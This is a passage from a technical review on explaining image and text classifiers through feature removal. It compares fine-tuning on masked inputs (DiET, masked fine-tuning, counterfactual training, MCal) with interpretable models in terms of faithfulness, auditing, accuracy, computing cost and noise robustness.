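There is also evidence that tuning on masked inputs can change which features a model uses, since some researchers do it for that purpose. *MaskTune* (2022) starts with a fully trained image classifier, masks the features it relies on most, and tunes it on the masked images so that it learns to use others and relies less on spurious ones. One pass through the data at a low learning rate was enough. With more passes or a higher rate, the classifier lost useful features it had already learned.

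MaskTune's masks hide the features the model relies on. DiET's masks are supposed to keep these features, so DiET should push the model towards new ones much less than MaskTune does. Random masks sometimes hide these features. The warning about longer training applies more clearly to random masks than to DiET, though DiET also trains for several rounds.

Mistakes in the masks can also matter. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) trains classifiers with masks that show which features they should not use. Of the mask errors it tests, enlarging the marked regions did the most damage, because they then covered some of the real evidence and made the classifier rely on it less. Unlike this method, DiET finds its own masks and matches the original's outputs, but if its search wrongly discards a feature that the original uses, training will teach the tuned network to work without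 it.

None of these experiments compares the features a network uses before and after tuning. One could do this by testing both versions on images whose features indicate different classes, such as the X-rays with the noise patch moved to the other class.

### What people expect an explanation to reflect

Hase and colleagues question whether people want a faithful account of the original model if it has never seen damaged inputs. They accept that replacing the features caused the drop in this model's confidence.

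They object that such explanations are "socially misaligned", Jacovi and Goldberg's term for explanations that convey a different kind of information than people expect. People expect to learn what the model learned from its data, so the data and the training algorithm should influence the explanation, but the random seed and the designer's incidental choices should not.

In their single-word sentiment classifier, a word's importance can depend heavily on the random seed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the classifier rates "excellent" as positive with a confidence of 0.95, and that the word's importance is the fall in confidence when the mask token replaces it. If the seed leaves the mask token at 0.90, the importance is 0.05. If the seed leaves it at 0.10, the importance is 0.85, even though the classifier may treat every word in the dictionary the same way in both cases. Training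 on masked copies would base the token's value on the data, moving it towards the share of positive words in the dictionary. If that share is half, the importance becomes 0.45.

This is a good argument against comparing with an arbitrary placeholder, but it doesn't show that the seed should never affect an explanation. In the hospital example, the seed may determine whether a network learns to read the shadow or the mark. The data support both equally, but a doctor would want to know which one the network uses. Hase and colleagues say that one purpose of explanation is to check whether a model relies on the intended features. They also acknowledge that their training cannot guarantee that the seed has no influence.

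*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) takes a stricter view. It calls a model's behaviour on inputs far from the data "extrapolation, not interpretation", and recommends replacing features only with realistic content. This leaves the original model unchanged but requires a generative model, which also needs checking. The method also cannot distinguish the two hospital models, because any realistic input with the shadow also has the mark, so both models always give the same answer.

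To find out which feature a model uses, we have to show it an image with the shadow but not the mark, and such images never occur in that hospital. The reversed X-rays were also unlike any in the dataset, and they revealed that the classifier relied on the patch. They were informative because the training data included patches and both kinds of lungs, and only the combinations were new. We learn less from a grey square, because the network may never have learned anything about grey squares.

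A model's reaction to grey squares is also part of its behavior, and sometimes it matters. Sridhar and colleagues point out that missingness bias is a risk whenever someone runs a model on a subset of its features, not only when explaining it. If a classifier changes "tumor" to "healthy" because part of a scan is black, a hospital that sometimes receives incomplete scans needs to know. But that change doesn't explain the classifier's prediction for a complete scan.

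*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the right method depends on whether one wants to understand a particular model or the correlations in the data. Averaging over realistic values for the removed features can give credit to a feature that the model never uses, while breaking the correlations produces impossible inputs. Tuning a model on random masks makes its explanations reflect the data more, because the model learns to use whatever evidence is left. Such explanations may suit a scientist who wants to know which parts of an X-ray carry information about pneumonia, but not someone investigating a particular classifier.

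### Auditing a model and deploying a new one

An auditor has to explain the model already in use. A tuned copy can suggest which features to investigate, but the auditor then has to confirm the answer on the original, for instance with inputs where two likely features would lead to different predictions. The auditor may also be unable to make a copy. Bhalla and colleagues list the need for full access to the training data and the original model as a limitation of DiET, although it also worked well in a small test with 1,500 unlabelled images.

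An auditor with no access to the model cannot determine which features it uses if the data are redundant. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) estimates feature importance using only a table of data and the model's predictions, and acknowledges that its explanations can therefore be true only to the data. The two hospital models produce the same table, so the method must give them the same explanation.

A developer can avoid the problem by deploying the tuned model, since its explanations then describe the model that people use. Madsen and colleagues make this a requirement. They want to measure how faithful an explanation is to one specific model, without a proxy, and they warn of dangerous discrepancies if the analysed model is not the deployed one. Their masked fine-tuning meets the requirement easily because it is also the step that turns a pretrained RoBERTa into a classifier, so there is no earlier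 classifier that the explanations could misrepresent.

Correcting the outputs doesn't entirely avoid the problem either. Sridhar and colleagues leave the network's weights frozen, but they write that MCal "fundamentally alters" the classifier and that the corrected version is the one to deploy. They report higher accuracy even on intact inputs, so the correction must change some predicted labels. This change is easier to inspect than a change to millions of weights, because it consists of one matrix and one list of numbers for each removal rate. Still, a hospital that switches to a corrected or tuned classifier needs the old one to explain the diagnoses the old one made.

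## Accuracy and computing cost compared with interpretable models

A developer who deploys a tuned model accepts any accuracy lost in tuning. Bhalla and colleagues present DiET as a way to get trustworthy explanations without the loss of performance they associate with interpretable models. Checking this claim requires measuring the accuracy of a tuned network and an interpretable model on the same task. The research on DiET, counterfactual training, masked fine-tuning and MCal provides a good deal of evidence on the accuracy of tuned networks, but no table comparing it with that of interpretable models.

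### What tuning costs on intact inputs

The clearest figures come from 2021, when Hase and colleagues trained ten BERT-Base models per dataset in the ordinary way and ten with counterfactual training. They then compared the best model from each group of ten:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Counterfactual training | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 85.84% | 85.08% | −0.76 |
| BoolQ | 74.16% | 73.76% | −0.40 |
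| FEVER | 89.66% | 89.72% | +0.06 |
| Evidence Inference | 58.81% | 57.35% | −1.46 |
| SST-2 | 92.89% | 92.43% | −0.46 |
| MultiRC | 68.96% | 67.76% | −1.20 |

Accuracy falls by 0.7 points on average. The 95% confidence intervals of the two models overlap on every dataset, so no single result is convincing. But accuracy fell on five of the six datasets, and a drop on at least five would happen by chance only about 11% of the time if each dataset were equally likely to go either way. Hase and colleagues call the gap small but consistent and do not identify its cause. A shortage of intact texts is unlikely to be the cause, since counterfactual training adds masked copies to each batch without removing any intact ones.

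In 2024, Madsen and colleagues tested masked fine-tuning with RoBERTa on 16 datasets and found no average loss of accuracy. Accuracy rose on some tasks, perhaps because masking discourages overfitting. However, the average excludes runs that failed to converge. The highest failure rate was on a synthetic task, where three out of five runs failed. At that rate, a developer would need 2.5 attempts on average to get one usable model. Madsen and colleagues expect better training settings to solve this, since they used defaults that were not meant for synthetic data.

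Masking every training input reduced accuracy on intact texts, probably because the model was almost never trained on a complete one. The number of masked tokens was equally likely to be anything from zero to the length of the text, so a 100-token text had only a 1 in 101 chance of staying intact.

Madsen and colleagues also report that a variant requiring less computation often worked. It trains the model only on intact texts, but uses masked validation texts to choose which epoch's model to keep. This may work because an early version of the model can still handle the mask token. The researchers still recommend masking half of each batch, which worked more consistently.

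For DiET, how often the tuned network agrees with the original puts an upper limit on the loss of accuracy. If two classifiers give the same label to 99.5% of images, their accuracies can differ by at most 0.5 percentage points. The agreement rates for the ordinary networks imply a loss of at most about 0.4 points on Hard MNIST and 0.5 points on the CelebA portraits. On the X-rays, the reported agreement was 1.00, which could have been rounded up from 0.995, so the loss there is also at most 0.5 points.

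These are good results, but the tasks were easy. Bhalla and colleagues tested DiET only with ResNet-18 on three small image datasets, and every original network had a test accuracy above 96%. The X-ray classifier only had to detect a patch of noise. An interpretable model might well do such tasks almost perfectly too, so these tests are a poor way to judge whether a black box is worth keeping over an interpretable model.

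### Random masks or selected masks

DiET trains on selected masks because Bhalla and colleagues believe that training on random ones reduces accuracy. They make this claim about select-then-predict models and give no accuracy figures for it.

A model with two weights shows how fine-tuning for feature removal could make predictions less accurate. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are exact copies of each other, each equally often −1 and 1, and that the label matches them 90% of the time. The model is f(x) = sigmoid(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), and removal sets a feature to 0. The model outputs 0.9 for an intact input with both features at 1 only if the two weights add up to log 9, or about 2.197. For it to output 0.9 when either feature is removed and the other is 1, each weight must be 2.197, so no pair of weights can do both.

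Now train this model with half of the cases intact and the other half spread evenly over the four possible masks. The best compromise sets both weights to about 1.25. If we instead train it on intact inputs and on a single selected mask that keeps x₁, it can set w₁ to 2.197 and w₂ to 0, and no compromise is necessary:

| Features kept | Correct output | Random masks | One selected mask |
|---|---|---|---|
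| x₁ and x₂ | 0.9 | 0.924 | 0.9 |
| x₁ only | 0.9 | 0.778 | 0.9 |
| x₂ only | 0.9 | 0.778 | 0.5 |
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Random masks make the model slightly overconfident on intact inputs, though its accuracy stays at 90%. The selected mask avoids this but leaves the model wrong when given only x₂. The conflict would also return if the search kept x₁ for some inputs and x₂ for others.

The conflict exists because the model is so small. A network that could detect a missing feature and then rely more on the remaining one would produce all four correct outputs. Madsen and colleagues make the same point about language models, which they expect to tolerate masking because these models have far more parameters than the task requires. A ResNet-18 has less spare capacity than RoBERTa, so both sides could be right about the networks they studied.

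The existing experiments don't settle the matter. Bhalla and colleagues compared DiET with random-mask training, but they measured only changes in output, not accuracy on intact images. The two methods also had different training targets.

Hase and colleagues briefly tried training some language models on masks from real explanations instead of random ones, in one case only during the last epoch. This took a lot of computation, and the explanations changed as the model changed. The resulting models sometimes had sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores similar to those of ordinary models, which Hase and colleagues take as a sign that these models were less robust than models trained on random masks. They give no accuracy figures for this trial either.

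The closest to a controlled test is Jethani and colleagues' comparison of REAL-X with BASE-X on MNIST. REAL-X, whose predictor trains on random masks, was one point more accurate than BASE-X, whose predictor trains on the selector's masks. Random masks did not reduce accuracy here, although both models were classifying images reduced to the selected pixels. None of these groups has run a fair test, which would tune two copies of the same trained network, one on random masks and one on selected masks, with the same targets and amount of computation, and compare their accuracy on intact inputs.

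### How much accuracy interpretable models lose

Whether a fine-tuned black box is more accurate than an interpretable model depends on the kind of model and data. For structured records, Rudin's examples suggest that an interpretable model can often match the black box's accuracy, in which case keeping and fine-tuning the black box has no accuracy advantage.

Additive models lose accuracy when the label depends on a combination of features, as in the four film reviews where "never" reversed the meaning of "bored" and "convinced". These models give each word a fixed score, and no choice of scores and threshold classifies more than three of the four reviews correctly. A small decision tree is also interpretable and can classify all four, so the loss comes from adding fixed scores rather than from interpretability in general.

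Select-then-predict models have a different disadvantage because the predictor receives only part of the input. REAL-X reached 93.8% accuracy on MNIST, where ordinary convolutional networks have long exceeded 99%. L2X came closer to that level only by encoding the digit in its choice of pixel.

But this comparison is slightly unfair to select-then-predict models, because a network tuned with DiET predicts from the whole image and uses the mask only to explain the prediction. A fairer comparison would use the tuned network's accuracy on masked images. On those images, it agreed with the original network's predictions for 98.7% of Hard MNIST images and 97.5% of the portraits, so restricting it to the explanation lowers accuracy by at most 1.3 and 2.5 points. DiET still seems to do better than REAL-X, though the datasets differ and DiET's masks may keep a larger share of each image.

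B-cos networks are the most serious challenge to the claim that interpretable models are less accurate. Böhle and colleagues reported in 2022 that B-cos versions of common image networks perform similarly to the ordinary versions on ImageNet, a much harder benchmark than any used to test DiET. Arya and colleagues found in 2024 that converting a trained network into a B-cos network often gives better accuracy than training one from scratch, and takes a fraction of the training. In 2025, Wang and colleagues reported that their converted language models performed about as well as conventionally fine-tuned ones, and Bassan and colleagues made a similar claim for their self-explaining networks.

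Bhalla and colleagues claimed in 2023 that DiET had an advantage over B-cos because it could start from any trained network and B-cos could not. Converting trained networks into B-cos models also weakens that advantage. B-cos training can still fail, as it did on their X-ray data, but that was a single failure on a small dataset and may reflect the training settings.

B-cos networks are the fair comparison for DiET because neither they nor DiET's feature attributions let a person follow the whole computation, as a short list of rules would. Someone who rejects B-cos networks as too opaque for this reason will not be persuaded by their accuracy.

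### Access, data and computing time

The methods differ more in what they require than in accuracy:

| Method | Access to the weights | Training | Explaining a new input |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiET | Yes | Alternates between tuning the network and optimising a mask for every training image | A new mask search |
| Random-mask tuning | Yes | Fine-tuning with masked inputs | A separate attribution method, often with hundreds of model runs |
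| MCal | No, only logits | Seconds, once the logits are available | A separate attribution method, as for random-mask tuning |
| B-cos conversion | Yes | Fine-tuning | Roughly one gradient computation |
| Select-then-predict | Trains new networks | Training from scratch | One run of the selector |

Random-mask tuning roughly doubles the work of fine-tuning. Counterfactual training doubles the number of inputs in each batch, and masked fine-tuning needs up to about twice as many epochs to reach its best result. The extra computation is modest for a model the size of RoBERTa-base, which Madsen and colleagues fine-tuned on a single graphics processor in 6 minutes to 6 hours 39 minutes, depending on the dataset. Masking did not lengthen these runs because they used the same fixed number of epochs with or without it and kept the best one. By comparison, ROAR trains 25 networks to evaluate one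 attribution method on one dataset.

Training on selected masks could require far more computation. Hase and colleagues estimate that computing real explanations throughout training would multiply the number of model runs by up to 1,000. Their models took 1.5 hours to train on SNLI, so a thousandfold increase would extend training to about two months. DiET avoids much of this computation by storing a mask for each training image and improving it each round instead of starting a new search.

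Computation grows with the dataset because each training image needs its own mask. With blocks 8 pixels wide, a 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet picture needs 784 mask values, so the 1.28 million training images need about a billion. Storing these values takes only about 4 gigabytes. Updating them is more demanding, because the network must run forwards and backwards on every image many times. Bhalla and colleagues ran all their experiments on one A100 graphics processor, but they give no training times and did not try a dataset of this size.

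They did test whether DiET could make do with less data. They had trained the original Hard MNIST network on 8,835 images. For this test, they tuned it on 1,500 unlabelled images from a separate part of the dataset and compared the result with tuning on the full training set. The figures are accuracies on about 8,500 test images after they removed the pixels that the explanations ranked lowest:

| Share of image removed | Tuned on full training set | Tuned on 1,500 images | Difference (points) |
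|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.7% | 96.2% | −1.5 |
| 95% | 96.6% | 93.7% | −2.9 |
| 98% | 73.8% | 69.1% | −4.7 |
| 99% | 23.4% | 28.8% | +5.4 |

Using the smaller sample lowered accuracy by 1.5 points at 90% removal and 2.9 points at 95%. At 99%, the network tuned on the smaller sample was more accurate, but both networks were wrong most of the time. The result is encouraging for anyone who has lost the original training data or cannot afford to label more. However, the 1,500 images came from the same artificial dataset as the rest, which has a limited range of backgrounds and distractors, so photographs from many sources may require a larger sample.

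MCal needs neither the model's weights nor its original training data. Fitting it takes seconds, but requires first running the model on intact and masked inputs to collect the logits. When Sridhar and colleagues fitted it on small samples, it overfitted, and the training loss kept falling while accuracy on new data hardly improved. They found no loss of accuracy on intact inputs, so MCal compares well with fine-tuning on this point.

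Training happens once, but people may want explanations for every prediction. Hase and colleagues timed explanation methods on Evidence Inference, which has the longest texts in their study. With a budget of 1,000 model runs per explanation, their search method took 5 hours to explain 500 texts at one level of sparsity, or 36 seconds per text. LIME took 18 seconds per text, and a plain gradient took 0.3 seconds. These times are for a graphics card released in 2018 and would be shorter on newer hardware, but the ratios show how much more computation removal-based methods need than a gradient.

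The most faithful explanations can take the most computation. In Madsen and colleagues' experiments, searching for the most damaging masking order often scored highest for faithfulness. The computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length, and they did not run it on the four datasets with the longest texts. On bAbI-2 with RoBERTa-base, the search took almost 21 hours, compared with 39 minutes for leaving out one word at a time and 2 minutes for gradients. The search and leaving out one word at a time scored almost the same on that dataset, 139.2 and 136.0.

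An interpretable model can have a large advantage in the computation needed for each explanation. For a hospital that explains thousands of scans a day, this may matter more than the computation needed for a single round of training. The hospital can save time with a tuned model by using gradient-based explanations, but these were usually less faithful in Madsen and colleagues' tests.

### Robustness to noise

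Tuning a network to ignore missing distractors might also help it cope with other kinds of image damage. Bhalla and colleagues tested this by adding two kinds of noise that neither network had been trained to withstand. Gaussian noise shifts each pixel value by a random amount, and a larger standard deviation means larger shifts. Bernoulli noise affects each pixel with a given probability.

| Noise | Hard MNIST, tuned | Hard MNIST, original | CelebA, tuned | CelebA, original |
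|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, 0.2 | 0.974 | 0.976 | 0.959 | 0.939 |
| Gaussian, 0.4 | 0.961 | 0.892 | 0.675 | 0.537 |
| Gaussian, 1.0 | 0.610 | 0.176 | 0.335 | 0.438 |
| Bernoulli, 0.1 | 0.962 | 0.969 | 0.867 | 0.807 |
| Bernoulli, 0.5 | 0.922 | 0.748 | 0.528 | 0.453 |
| Bernoulli, 0.75 | 0.718 | 0.300 | 0.393 | 0.364 |
| Bernoulli, 0.9 | 0.182 | 0.155 | 0.348 | 0.356 |

The tuned network was more accurate in 10 of the 14 cases. The gains were largest on Hard MNIST, where accuracy under the strongest Gaussian noise rose from 17.6% to 61%. In three of the other four cases, tuning lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. On CelebA under the strongest Gaussian noise, it lowered accuracy by more than 10 points, to about the level expected from guessing among three equally common classes.

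These gains may be specific to the datasets. Hard MNIST already contains patches of noise as distractors, so training on it can teach a network to ignore noise. The results also cover only one kind of tuning and one small architecture, so they don't show whether random-mask tuning would have the same effect.

### Large language models

There is little evidence about the large models that people now use. The largest model in these tuning experiments is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Sridhar and colleagues (2026) retrained on masked medical exam questions. Retraining did little to reduce the bias in this model, and they do not report how it affected accuracy. MCal did not lower accuracy on the MedQA questions, but each question had only a few possible answers.

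MCal is harder to use when a model generates free text, because each word in the vocabulary is a separate class. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, its matrix would have 2.5 billion entries. A diagonal matrix would need only 50,000, but diagonal matrices worked less well than full ones in Sridhar and colleagues' comparison. When they tested GPT-4o-mini, they avoided the problem by asking the model to choose among four drugs, and they used only selected questions.

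Masked fine-tuning doesn't transfer directly to generative models either. For classification, Madsen and colleagues suggest converting a generative model into a masked one, and they cite other researchers' work to describe this as fairly straightforward. The GPT-2 model that Vafa and colleagues tuned and the text classifiers that Wang and colleagues converted were all much smaller than Llama-3.1-8B.

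Accuracy on one task would also be too narrow a measure for a general-purpose model. A classifier performs only one task, so a 0.7-point drop in accuracy reflects most of the harm from tuning. A chatbot that keeps its score on medical questions might still get worse at arithmetic or at following instructions, and none of these experiments tested for that. Explaining its answers would also take a lot of computation, because 1,000 runs per explanation means processing the whole prompt 1,000 times.
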